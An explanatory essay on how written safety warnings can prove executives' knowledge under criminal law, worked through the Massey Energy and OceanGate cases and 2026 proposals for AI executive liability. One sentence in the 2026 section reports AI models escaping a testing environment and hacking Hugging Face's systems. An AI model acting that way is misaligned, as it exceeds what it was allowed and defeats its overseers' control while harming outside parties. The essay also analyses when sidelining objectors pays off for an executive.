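# Written safety warnings as leverage when executives are liable for what they knew

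## How a written warning can prove what an executive knew

In most criminal cases a prosecutor has to prove both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. A company director who causes a death while unaware of any danger may still owe the family money, but on many charges she has committed no crime. Knowledge-based liability depends on what a person knew or consciously ignored, as well as what happened. Some civil penalties also require this kind of proof. US juries can usually award punitive damages (money meant to punish rather than to compensate) only against a defendant who consciously disregarded safety or did something worse.

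Executives are hard to convict under rules that make them liable for what they knew, because they usually act through subordinates and can later say that nobody told them. A written warning is any dated record in which an employee tells a superior about a danger, such as a memo, email, report or bug-tracker ticket. It makes ignorance harder to claim, which is the basis for the argument that dissenting employees gain leverage within companies by putting their objections on record.

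1. The offence requires that the executive was aware of a risk.
2. Awareness is hard to prove, because it is a fact about somebody's mind.
3. A dated warning to a named executive supplies the proof.
4. The executive can foresee this on the day the warning arrives. An override, meaning a decision to go ahead despite a written warning, now carries a higher chance of conviction if something goes wrong.
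5. Fixing the problem therefore becomes cheaper relative to an override, and the executive is more likely to fix it.

This can fail between steps 4 and 5. An executive who foresees what a memo would prove may find it easier to sideline the person about to write it than to fix the safety problem. Sidelining means dismissing, demoting or excluding someone so that their warnings are never made or never reach the people who decide. The executive's choice depends on the drawbacks of each option and on the mental state that the offence requires.

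### Four mental states

The standard American vocabulary for culpability comes from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1962. The Code has no legal force until a legislature adopts it, but many legislatures have borrowed from it. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence.

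Suppose an executive keeps a boiler running with a cracked safety valve, and the boiler bursts and kills a worker. She acted purposely if she meant to cause the death. She acted knowingly if she was aware that a death was practically certain. She acted recklessly if she consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, and doing so deviated grossly from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in her place. She acted negligently, in the Code's sense, if she should have been aware of such a risk but was not, and her failure to see it deviated grossly from reasonable care.

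The difference between recklessness and negligence is whether the executive perceived the risk, which can be identical in both cases. A memo in her inbox is evidence that she did. Where a statute prescribes no mental state, section 2.02(3) of the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough.

A memo is better at proving that an executive knew of a circumstance than that she knew what would result. An engineer's warning that a valve might fail does not make the executive practically certain that someone will die. But if the offence is knowingly running a boiler without a required inspection, an email saying "the inspection is four months overdue" provides most of the proof of knowledge by itself. Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes that it does not. The 2015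 conviction of the coal executive Don Blankenship concerned violations of safety rules, not deaths.

The defence can use that last exception, because a memo proves that somebody warned the executive but not that she believed the warning. She may testify that she read it, asked two other engineers and honestly concluded that its author was wrong. A jury is more likely to believe her if the file contains an analysis from the time that disagrees with the warning. So "proves" in step 3 is a little too strong. The memo supports an inference about what she believed, and how strongly it does so depends on what else is in the file.

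### Willful blindness

An executive might also try leaving the memo unopened. The Supreme Court considered a similar tactic in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case available on FindLaw. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything except the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, so there were no US patent markings on it. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but didn't tell him about the copying. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote an opinion that found no infringement.

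Liability for inducing others to infringe a patent requires knowledge, and no direct evidence showed that Pentalpha had known of the patent in the period at issue. The Supreme Court still upheld the verdict against it, eight to one, on the ground of willful blindness. A defendant is willfully blind if it personally believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid finding out. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, but the justices rejected that test as too loose because someone who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is only reckless. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the decision was the first in which the Court allowed willful blindness to substitute for actual knowledge, and the standard potentially extends to all federal criminal cases that involve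 knowledge.

An executive who already suspects that the valve is cracked has arguably met both conditions if she tells her engineers to keep the subject out of email, or removes the one who keeps raising it. Pentalpha's experience with its lawyer suggests that commissioning a safety review would not help her much if she withheld the dissenting engineer's measurements from the reviewers.

The willful blindness doctrine is much weaker against an executive who arranges early on for bad news to travel slowly. If she suspects nothing in particular, she does not believe that any specific problem is highly probable, so she may be negligent but is probably not willfully blind. This leaves room for executives to sideline likely objectors, and the best time for them to do so is before anyone has raised a specific objection.

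### Offences for which a warning matters less

Some offences require no proof that the executive knew of the violation. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was the chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and prosecutors charged both the company and Park personally under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Park testified that he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

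The Court upheld the conviction and set out what lawyers now call the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The prosecution makes its case by showing that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. He can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but not that he was unaware of it. Three justices dissented because they thought the judge's instructions had left the jury without a real standard, although they agreed that an officer could be guilty for a lack of care.

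A memo matters less under this doctrine, but it can still be useful evidence. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about similar conditions in Philadelphia, where largely the same people were in charge of sanitation. The justices held that the trial judge had rightly admitted the letter because it rebutted Park's claim that he could safely rely on his subordinates. They remarked that juries may want more than corporate bylaws before they find someone culpable. More importantly, an executive who is liable whether or not she knew about a problem gains little by not knowing, and has good reason to want warnings early.

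Other charges require more than knowledge. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers to the criminal exposure of AI developers, describes the 2014 indictment of FedEx for shipping drugs on behalf of illegal online pharmacies. The government alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had repeatedly warned the company, but it dropped the case four days into the trial. The guide concludes that aiding and abetting, or conspiracy, generally requires purposeful help, and that knowledge combined with indifference is usually not enough. So an employee's warning that a product will injure people is stronger evidence for a charge of recklessness than a warning that criminals are misusing the product is for a charge of helping them.

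The record is mixed even on recklessness. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. They argued that Ford's executives knew of the design flaw and accepted it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Just Security contrasts this with *People v. Knoller* (2007), in which a San Francisco woman's dogs killed a neighbour. People had told her that the dogs had killed livestock, had advised her to muzzle and train them, and had witnessed or suffered about thirty earlier incidents. The California Supreme Court held that awareness of endangering another person's life was enough for implied malice, the mental state for second-degree murder. An executive several levels above the danger is harder to tie to it than Knoller, who held the leash herself.

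### From the inbox to the courtroom

A warning can only serve as evidence if someone outside the company gets hold of it. In US civil suits this happens through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, including damaging ones. Prosecutors can obtain the same records by grand jury subpoena or search warrant. The main obstacle is privilege, the rule that keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client out of evidence. A company can claim it for messages in which employees give its lawyers information needed for legal advice. The rule doesn't protect the underlying facts, so an engineer may refuse to produce her letter to the legal department but must still answer when a lawyer asks what she knew about the hazard. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary safety email does not generally make it privileged, and communications made to further a crime or fraud lose the protection.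 The privilege belongs to the company, so a board that decides to cooperate with prosecutors can waive it and hand over a memo that the chief executive wants to withhold.

A warning carries little weight in court unless it describes a specific danger. The FedEx case was dismissed after the judge asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with the company and had never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies. According to Just Security, AI developers will rarely be liable for being aware of generalised risks, and prosecutors would need something like repeated, credible warnings of specific, imminent and serious harm, followed by a refusal to adopt feasible safeguards. This standard is awkward for people who work on AI safety, because much of what worries them is behaviour that nobody can yet specify.

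The warning also needs a named recipient, because recklessness depends on what a particular person knew. A message to a group mailbox may show that the company had the information without showing that the chief executive did. There must also be proof that the executive received the warning, such as a reply, a forwarded copy or the minutes of a meeting. Park provided this proof himself when he testified that he had discussed the agency's January 1972 letter about Baltimore with his head of legal affairs.

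Finally, the warning has to arrive while the recipient can still act on it. The January letter reached Park about two months before inspectors returned to Baltimore, where they found that conditions had improved but rodents had still contaminated some food. One of the five counts was based on that second visit. If the letter had arrived the evening before, Park could have said with some justification that there was nothing he could do.

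### An invented example with numbers

The following figures are invented to show how the incentives interact. An executive is deciding whether to ship a product that has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. If she is convicted, her total penalty, counting prison, disgrace and lost income, is 4,000 units. Her expected penalty is *h* × *q* × *C*, where *h* is the chance of harm, *q* the chance of conviction if harm happens, and *C* the total penalty.

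| What she does | Cost up front | Chance of conviction after harm | Expected cost of conviction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ships, no memo exists | 0 | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| Ships despite a memo (override) | 0 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Fixes the problem | 60 | none | 0 | 60 |
| Sidelines the author before the memo is sent, then ships | 20 | 15% | 30 | 50 |
| The same, where retaliation law raises the price of sidelining | 50 | 15% | 30 | 80 |

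Without a memo, she ships, because 20 is less than 60. With a memo, she fixes the problem, because 60 is less than 100. If those were her only choices, the memo would have changed her decision and the five-step argument would be right.

But she can also sideline the author before the author acts. This costs her 20 and leaves a 15% chance of conviction instead of 10%, because a dismissed engineer can still testify and the dismissal may look like a deliberate step to avoid learning something. Including the risk of conviction, her total cost is 50, which is less than the cost of fixing the problem. Suppose a law against retaliation (punishing an employee for a report that the law protects) raises the cost of sidelining to 50. Her total is then 80, and she fixes the problem. In this example she switches to fixing it once sidelining costs more than 30, so even a modest penalty would be enough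 if she expects to pay it.

Once the memo has arrived, dismissing its author does not remove the evidence and adds the cost of the dismissal, for a total of at least 120. An employee who says she may have to put something in writing is therefore in a worse position than one who has already done so.

Whether the executive fixes a problem also depends on the cost of the fix. Without the prospect of a memo, the executive makes only repairs that cost less than 20. The prospect of a memo raises that limit to 50 when sidelining is cheap and to 80 when it is expensive. A memo that has already arrived raises it to 100. Some fixes, such as cancelling a launch, may cost more than that.

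The example assumes, above all, that the executive expects to be caught and weighs the consequences calmly. The 5% also has to be her own estimate, and it usually won't be, because an engineer has less need to write a memo to an executive who already agrees about the danger. If her estimate is below 3%, she does better by overriding the engineer than by approving the fix, even with the memo in evidence. Many executives will also put the chance of conviction well under 50%, which would be reasonable given how the Pinto case ended. Arithmetic can't show whether people respond to such odds at all, so that has to come from experiments on punishment.

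The table also omits the option of commissioning an outside review that finds the risk acceptable. Suppose this costs the executive 10 units and lowers the chance of conviction after harm from 50% to 20%. Her total is then 50, which is again less than the cost of fixing the problem. If the review is honest, leaving the problem unfixed may be the right outcome. If she chose the reviewer to get that answer, the memo has led to more paperwork but no fix.

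### Calls for personal liability in 2026

These questions became more pressing for AI companies in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion piece at Common Dreams, compared the heads of AI companies to drunk drivers, whom the state jails because they greatly raise the chance of an accident. In the example, a penalty of that sort could apply before the 5% risk led to any harm. The piece also asked whether executives would add safeguards if they faced prosecution, and identified a possible loophole in current hacking law, which is that a company could say it had no idea what its program was going to do. A specific internal warning would rebut that claim.

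On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Executives who violate the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed a narrower bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported its introduction on 1 October. Murphy said it would force the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly or face prison.

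How much a written warning would matter under the Hawley–Murphy bill depends on the bill's wording. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports Hawley's preview, in which prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a broader rule, under which developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking capabilities. "Reason to know" does not require awareness, so under that version an executive would gain less by avoiding warnings. Developers test their models for hacking ability and often publish the results, so their knowledge of the capability may seldom be in doubt. An internal memo would probably matter more as evidence of whether the safeguards were reasonable.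 On 9 November, the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) still described the bill as one that might pass.

Among calls for executive liability, the closest to the argument about memos comes from Tsetis (2026), an investor. In *Giorgos Tsetis: no one is personally accountable for AI*, a commentary for Fortune, he argues that leaders should face personal consequences if they ship systems they know to be seriously risky, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal. Tsetis discloses investments in the AI companies Anthropic, xAI, Positron AI and Lila.

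He draws on his years running Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. Personal liability, he writes, kept him awake at night and led him to make sure he heard about problems early, before anyone could play them down. The sidelining option in the example would suggest the opposite. The kind of liability he faced may explain the difference. Dietary supplements come under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the statute in *Park*, and an executive who can be convicted without having known of a problem has good reason to ask for bad news. For AI, he proposes punishing leaders who know of a risk and go ahead, and his experience with supplements is weaker evidence of how executives would behave under that rule.

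## Massey Energy: the Ross memo and the conviction of Don Blankenship

In 2009, Don Blankenship, who ran the coal company Massey Energy, asked Bill Ross why the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) kept citing Massey's mines for violations. He asked even though a criminal statute exposed him to prosecution for willful breaches of mine safety rules. Ross had worked at MSHA for more than thirty years and had supervised ventilation for one of its districts. Massey had hired him in 2008 to improve its compliance.

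In June 2009 Ross met with a member of Massey's board and Stephanie Ojeda, one of the company's in-house lawyers. According to *Brief of Appellant* (Taylor, Smith and Delinsky, 2016), which Blankenship's lawyers filed to challenge his conviction, Blankenship had requested the interview. His chief operating officer, Chris Adkins, passed the request on with a list of questions, including how Massey could reduce its violations. Ojeda wrote up Ross's answers in a memo and emailed it to Blankenship on 25 June, according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication. Other senior executives also received the memo. Ross was answering a question from the top of the company, so he had no reason to think of himself as a dissenter.

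### What Ross reported and recommended

Ross said that inspectors considered Massey an outlaw firm that promised to improve and never did. He said crews mined coal until inspectors caught a problem, and only then fixed it. He described the attitude at many Massey operations as "if you can get the footage, we can pay the fines", meaning that they would accept fines in order to dig the planned distance.

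West Virginia Public Broadcasting, which covered the trial, reported two further complaints. One was that too many foremen lacked experience and training and often told miners to do things that broke federal and state rules. The other was that there were too few miners, which Ross considered the biggest problem. Foremen at his training courses had told him they worked with "skeleton crews" and could not finish their assigned work in a 10-to-12-hour shift.

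Ross then wrote a second memo proposing solutions. Marra reports in *Ross Safety Recommendations Kept Confidential at Massey* that Ross recommended retraining inexperienced managers, hiring more staff, changing the company's attitude to MSHA and strengthening its safety procedures. In July he emailed Ojeda that he was "thrilled about a new Massey Energy Company". Six years later, he broke down on the witness stand when a prosecutor asked how he had felt about sharing his recommendations. "I thought good things were going to happen," he said.

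### What Massey did next

Blankenship recorded his own phone calls. In a call on 29 June, four days after Ojeda sent the memo, Blankenship said the memo would be "a terrible document to be in discovery" if Massey had a fatal accident. In another call, quoted by West Virginia Public Broadcasting, he told an executive that Ross's interview was worse than an article in the *Charleston Gazette*, a local newspaper. He added that he had meant to keep it privileged and confidential, and that he didn't really know what to do with it.

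Massey did try to reduce violations that summer. Blankenship ordered the Hazard Elimination Program. When Adkins proposed a 20% cut in violations, Blankenship crossed out the number and wrote 50%. At the launch, Adkins told mine supervisors that he was in charge of production and that they were not to break the law. In an October memo that West Virginia Public Broadcasting quotes, Blankenship complained to Adkins that the effort so far was "first grade" and that the violations would come back to haunt them. David Hughart, a former division president who testified for the government, said the program had improved conditions.

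It is hard to know how much of this to credit to Ross. Blankenship's lawyers date the program to the spring and summer of 2009, so some of it may have come before the interview. Some miners from Upper Big Branch, the Massey mine in West Virginia that later exploded, testified that they had not known about the program. In a July call about a company release, Blankenship said that mentioning the program would give Massey a chance to "do some propaganda".

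Ross told Blankenship in a meeting that year that each mine section needed one more miner. Blankenship asked whether he knew how much that would cost, and Ross answered that the one thing Massey could not afford was a mine disaster. According to Ross, the company never took his advice on hiring. In September Blankenship told Massey's president that he needed to get a thousand people off the payroll, and early in 2010 the company cut staff at Upper Big Branch.

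On 5 April 2010, less than two months after those cuts, an explosion at the mine killed 29 men. Prosecutors blamed a build-up of coal dust that better ventilation and housekeeping would have prevented. Blankenship's lawyers blamed a sudden inflow of natural gas and said MSHA had made it worse by insisting on a ventilation plan that reduced the airflow where miners were working.

### The charges and the verdict

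Prosecutors worked their way up the company. They convicted the security chief at Upper Big Branch of making false statements and attempting to destroy documents. A superintendent at the mine pleaded guilty to conspiring to thwart inspectors, and so did Hughart. A grand jury indicted Blankenship in November 2014 and revised the charges the following March.

The revised indictment had three counts. The first alleged a conspiracy to willfully violate mine safety standards and to defraud the government by thwarting its inspections. The other two alleged false statements to the Securities and Exchange Commission and securities fraud, because Massey had told investors after the explosion that it did not condone violations. No count charged Blankenship with causing the 29 deaths.

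The trial began on 1 October 2015. The government called 27 witnesses and the defence called none. The jury deliberated for ten days and twice reported a deadlock. On 3 December it convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate safety standards and acquitted him of the other charges. The offence was a misdemeanor, and Judge Irene Berger imposed the maximum penalty of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

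The acquittals are a little surprising if the memo was as damaging as Blankenship feared. Ross's remark about paying the fines contradicts a public statement that Massey did not condone violations at least as directly as it proves a conspiracy in the mine. But Berger had given the jury different definitions of "willfully" for different counts. On the false-statements count, the jury had to find that Blankenship knew his conduct was unlawful, while on the safety count it had additional ways to find willfulness.

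### Four ways to act willfully

The safety statute makes it a crime for a mine operator to "willfully" violate a mandatory standard, and it covers anyone who controls or supervises a mine. Berger told the jury that a person with supervisory authority acts willfully in any of four situations:

1. He knows that the mine is not doing something a safety standard requires, and he knowingly lets the omission continue.
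2. He knowingly takes an action that he knows will cause a violation.
3. He knowingly fails to take an action that is necessary to comply.
4. He acts, or fails to act, with reckless disregard for whether a violation will result.

The defence objected to all four instructions, most strongly to the last. It relied on *Bryan v. United States* (1998), an unlicensed gun-dealing case in which the Supreme Court wrote that a willful crime generally requires knowledge that the conduct is unlawful. It also cited *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a civil case in which the Court accepted recklessness as willfulness but remarked that criminal law is different. Taylor and colleagues argued that the fourth instruction let the jury convict an executive over a staffing budget even if he had neither wanted nor expected anyone to break a rule. This mattered because the prosecutor had told the jury it was "probably true"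 that Blankenship didn't want violations.

In January 2017 a three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers West Virginia, unanimously upheld the conviction. In the panel's opinion, *United States of America v. Donald L. Blankenship*, Wynn (2017) noted that the Supreme Court had called "willfully" a word of many meanings and had offered its definition in *Bryan* only as a general matter. The Fourth Circuit had held in *RSM v. Herbert* (2006) that a gun dealer who kept making the same paperwork errors after repeated official warnings had acted willfully by showing plain indifference to the law. It had also approved an instruction about reckless disregard in a 1984 mining case.

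Wynn's other main argument came from the statute's history. In 1974 another appeals court had interpreted "willfully" in the previous coal-mining law to include reckless disregard, and Congress used the same word when it replaced that law in 1977. According to a Senate report from that year, operators still found it cheaper to pay penalties than to make their mines safe. Wynn wrote that if executives faced no personal liability, they would treat fines as a licence fee, and he thought the evidence showed Blankenship doing that.

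Three coal trade associations had argued that if recklessness was enough to convict, operators would avoid close oversight of safety, because it could give them knowledge that would be used against them. Wynn replied that avoiding oversight would not protect them. The instruction his court had approved in 1984 defined reckless disregard to include closing one's eyes to a safety standard that one should have known about. This is a looser test than recklessness under the *Model Penal Code*, and it gives a mine executive less to gain by avoiding written warnings.

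Blankenship then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Wall, Wood and colleagues, in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, replied for the government that the dispute over recklessness did not affect the result. The jury had convicted him of conspiracy, and they argued that the separate instruction on that charge already required it to find that he knew his conduct was unlawful. If they were right, the looser definition cannot explain why he was convicted on the safety count and acquitted on the others. The Court declined to take the case in October 2017, five months after he had left prison.

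### The memo among the other evidence

In closing argument, prosecutors called Ojeda's memo the "single most important document in the case". The Associated Press's *WV Mine Explosion Trial Update* (2015) described Ross's comments in it as a focal point for prosecutors. Prosecutors also had a good deal of other evidence, and Blankenship's lawyers had an answer to most of it.

| Evidence | What it helped to prove | The defence's answer |
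| --- | --- | --- |
| MSHA found 549 violations at Upper Big Branch in 2009, and Blankenship received daily reports of citations | He knew that violations were frequent | He wanted the reports in order to reduce violations, and they gave little detail |
| The Ross memo | He had heard what caused the violations | He had asked for Ross's views himself |
| His notes to managers, such as one saying that ventilation could wait | He put production first | Chris Blanchard, who ran the mine, said that none of the notes told him to break a rule |
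| Blanchard's testimony that Blankenship thought fines cheaper than compliance | He accepted violations as a business cost | Blanchard denied that they had any agreement to violate the rules |
| The staff cut in early 2010 | He acted against advice | He did not believe that more miners would reduce citations |

Even without Ross, prosecutors could have proved that Blankenship knew about the violations. Only two other mines in the country had received a larger number of serious citations in the 15 months before the explosion. When Wynn explained why continuing violations after warnings is willful, he relied on cases about warnings from government officials, and MSHA had been issuing such warnings for years.

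Ross, an experienced former regulator, had told Blankenship that the violations were caused by short staffing, poor training and a habit of paying fines, all of which a chief executive can change. A list of citations alone would be consistent with bad luck, or with the defence's claim that violations are unavoidable in a large coal mine. In rebuttal, the prosecutor argued that Blankenship could have stopped most of the violations by spending a little more money and time, and the memo supported that claim better than any number of citations could.

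The recordings may have been as important as the memo. The email showed that Ojeda had sent the memo, while the recorded calls showed that Blankenship had understood it and had thought about how it would look in court after a death. Prosecutors rarely have a defendant's own recording of himself explaining why a document is dangerous. Blankenship had made about 1,600 recordings, and the government played excerpts from 20.

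Ross's testimony helped the prosecution less than his memo suggested it would. On cross-examination he agreed that Blankenship wanted fewer citations and had never suggested that anyone break the law. He could not think why a man conspiring to violate safety rules would start recording every violation. He also conceded that his case for hiring was anecdotal and that he hadn't known the staffing at Upper Big Branch. Given these answers, and because Massey had asked for the warning, the defence could present it as proof of good intentions.

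### How a privileged memo reached the jury

Blankenship had reason to think no jury would read the memo, because a company lawyer had written it after a confidential interview. Ross's follow-up recommendations were also labeled as protected by attorney-client privilege, and Marra presumes Ojeda added the label. Ross testified that he didn't know why his concerns had stayed secret, and that he had expected the company to share them with everyone at Massey.

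When Ross took the stand, the defence asked Berger to redact parts of the memo because they repeated complaints from unnamed people whom nobody could question. She refused because she had already admitted the memo into evidence. Blankenship did not include privilege among his four grounds for appeal, and Wynn's opinion doesn't discuss it.

The most likely explanation is that Blankenship no longer controlled the company's privilege, because he had retired in December 2010. The following month another coal producer, Alpha Natural Resources, agreed to buy Massey for $8.5 billion. *United States of America v. Don Blankenship* (Kentucky Law Journal, 2015) describes how Alpha paid a $210 million settlement in exchange for immunity for the company, but not for individuals. As the new owner, Alpha had good reason to cooperate and little reason to protect a former chief executive. If Alpha waived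 the privilege, that would explain how prosecutors could use the memo, although Berger may instead have applied the crime-fraud exception.

Under either explanation, Blankenship had misjudged how much protection the privilege label gave. The label keeps a memo secret only as long as the company wants it secret, and a fatal accident can change who runs the company and what its owners want.

### The interviews that prosecutors did not disclose

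In March 2016 Blankenship's lawyers complained to the Justice Department that the prosecution had withheld evidence that might have helped him. Ashton (2018), in *Report of Investigation into the Conduct of Former United States Attorney*, found their original allegations without merit. But her office, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, also discovered that prosecutors had failed to give the defence 61 memoranda of witness interviews, though they had handed over about 370 others.

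Ashton concluded that the two lead prosecutors, Booth Goodwin and Steven Ruby, had recklessly violated the department's disclosure policies and so committed professional misconduct, but she did not find that they had meant to hide anything. She also found too little evidence that they had violated *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court decision that requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the accused, because a Brady violation requires harm to the defence. Members of the prosecution team told her office that the defence already had the relevant statements from other sources and had used them in cross-examination. Blankenship's lawyers declined to explain how the omission had hurt him.

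In April 2018 his new lawyers asked the trial court to vacate the conviction. A magistrate judge recommended granting the request, but Berger denied it in 2020. The Fourth Circuit upheld her decision in 2021, so the conviction stands.

### Why the memo did not change the decision

Blankenship foresaw the legal risk of a written warning, as the leverage argument requires. Within four days of the memo, he said on tape how it could hurt Massey in court. Over the next nine months he demanded fewer violations, but he did not hire the miners Ross had asked for, and the number of miners at the mine fell.

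One reason may be that Blankenship was thinking of a civil suit. He spoke of discovery, and in a civil suit over a fatal accident the company would normally pay the damages. Nothing he said on the calls that reporters quoted suggests that he expected to go to prison. Even if he had, the maximum for a first offence was a year, which he had to weigh against the cost of an extra miner in every section. He also thought he could reduce the danger from the memo at almost no cost by keeping it confidential.

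Blankenship may also have disagreed with Ross. Both Ross and Blanchard testified that Blankenship did not believe hiring was the way to reduce citations. An executive who thinks the proposed fix won't work has little reason to pay for it, even if the memo would look bad later.

Nobody was using the memo to pressure Blankenship. Ross did not know that Blankenship was afraid of it. He thought Massey had accepted his advice, so he didn't press the point with the board or threaten to go back to his old agency. He wrote two more memos criticising the effort to reduce violations, but the trial produced no evidence that Blankenship saw either of them. A warning can be strong evidence even if its author doesn't understand its legal value, but to bargain with it, the author must know that value and be able to make the executive worry about it before anyone is hurt. Ross learned how Blankenship had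 reacted only after the explosion, too late for the memo to help the miners, though it could still help convict Blankenship.

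## OceanGate: an inspection report and the dismissal of its author

David Lochridge, the director of marine operations and chief pilot at OceanGate, wrote his warning to put it on record. The next day, his chief executive, Stockton Rush, argued with him about it for two hours. OceanGate was a small company in Everett, Washington, that planned to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. Rush, who co-founded the company, wanted to make the trip in Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull glued to titanium ends. Carbon fibre was cheaper and weaker than the usual steel alloy, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company's CEO*.

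By January 2018, customers had paid deposits for dives later that year. Lochridge raised his concerns with Rush again that month, and Rush asked him to inspect Titan, according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*. The engineers were about to hand the vessel over to Lochridge's department, so inspecting it was part of his job.

### What Lochridge wrote

Lochridge's ten-page internal report, dated 18 January 2018, goes through the vessel part by part and recommends a correction for each fault (OceanGate, 2018). The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) counts 26 items in it that needed correction or further attention. Lochridge did not want OceanGate to use Titan in its upcoming trials until the company had dealt with these items.

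Some of the faults were small, such as two missing bolts and equipment held on with zip ties. Lochridge's main concern was the hull. He could not examine the outside because the engineers had already coated it, but offcuts from the ends of the cylinder had visible voids, and layers of the carbon fibre were coming apart. He warned that repeated dives could cause fatigue between the layers. He asked for a non-destructive inspection of the hull and the glued joints, to find hidden flaws without cutting the material. He wanted the results before anyone dived in the vessel, and he recommended uncrewed pressure tests that April.

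Lochridge also recorded that the director of engineering had refused to give him the pressure-test records for the viewport. On the day of the inspection, Lochridge had no access to the oxygen system, the batteries or the control computers. When he set fire to a sample of the cabin flooring for about three seconds, it kept burning and gave off toxic fumes.

The report is useful as evidence because it was specific and arrived months before the first deep dive. Its main weakness is that Lochridge wrote only that nobody could know whether the hull was sound without an inspection, not that it would fail. A defendant could describe this as a request for more data.

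### The dismissal and the complaint

On 19 January, Lochridge met with Rush. The director of engineering, the chief operating officer and a human resources representative also attended. Rush recorded the meeting, so there is no doubt that he received the warning. He said OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that Lochridge's idea of the right way to proceed was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". Rush told Lochridge he would probably lose his job.

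OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later. The termination letter said that he and Rush were at an impasse over the hull and that "the only option was termination of your employment". An executive worried about how the warning would look in court would be unlikely to have put that in writing. Firing Lochridge also left the evidence in place, so Rush probably did it to remove an obstacle to the dives.

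On 6 February, Lochridge complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids retaliation against seamen who report safety violations. He objected in particular to Rush's plan to test the hull at *Titanic* depth with people inside. An OSHA investigator emailed the Coast Guard about the case on 26 February, but he wrote to someone who no longer handled such complaints. A forensic search years later found that the email had never arrived.

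OceanGate sued Lochridge on 25 June, alleging among other things that he had broken his intellectual property agreement by sharing confidential information with OSHA. Both sides sent in their evidence, but the investigator had a large backlog and never began investigating. He later called the lawsuit "a big red flag". Washington State had no law at the time against lawsuits meant to silence critics, because its supreme court had struck down the previous one in 2015 and a replacement took effect only in 2021.

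Lochridge withdrew his complaint on 13 December 2018, saying that he and his wife wanted the ordeal to be over. An OSHA case list recorded the outcome as "Settled Other". The U.S. Coast Guard does not give the terms of the settlement. It also places the settlement a year and a half before August 2019, or about February 2018, which cannot be right because OceanGate had not yet sued him.

Nobody enforced the law against retaliation, so it did little to penalize OceanGate for firing Lochridge. The Coast Guard's investigators called this a missed opportunity and thought early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or abandon its *Titanic* plans. Lochridge told GeekWire that OSHA had received everything it needed and "let us down".

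OceanGate later carried out one kind of test that Lochridge had recommended. On 26 June 2018, the day after suing him, it lowered the empty vessel to 4,000 metres in the Bahamas. It may have planned this test anyway, since the investigators found that it had taken no action in response to his report. Rush and an engineer had already made the first manned dive, to three metres, less than three weeks after OceanGate dismissed Lochridge.

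### A warning from outside the company

Some submersible experts were also worried, and at a conference in February 2018 they decided to write to Rush. More than 20 people signed the letter, warning that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe and urging Rush to follow the industry's established practices. The exhibit list in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* dates the letter to 27 March.

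Many of them knew each other through the Marine Technology Society, a professional association. Its board decided that the letter fell outside the society's by-laws and never formally sent it, but Rush received a draft. When he phoned the chairman of the society's committee on manned submersibles to complain and said he was leaving the society, the chairman told him he had never paid to join.

The letter would have made it harder for Rush to claim later that Lochridge was a lone pessimist. Rush could not fire the people who wrote it, but they had no authority to stop him from diving.

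### What happened to later objectors

The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that Lochridge's dismissal signaled to the remaining senior staff that they should keep opposing views to themselves. Even so, OceanGate's first director of engineering, who had often responded to Lochridge's concerns with hostility, refused to approve the 2019 *Titanic* expedition.

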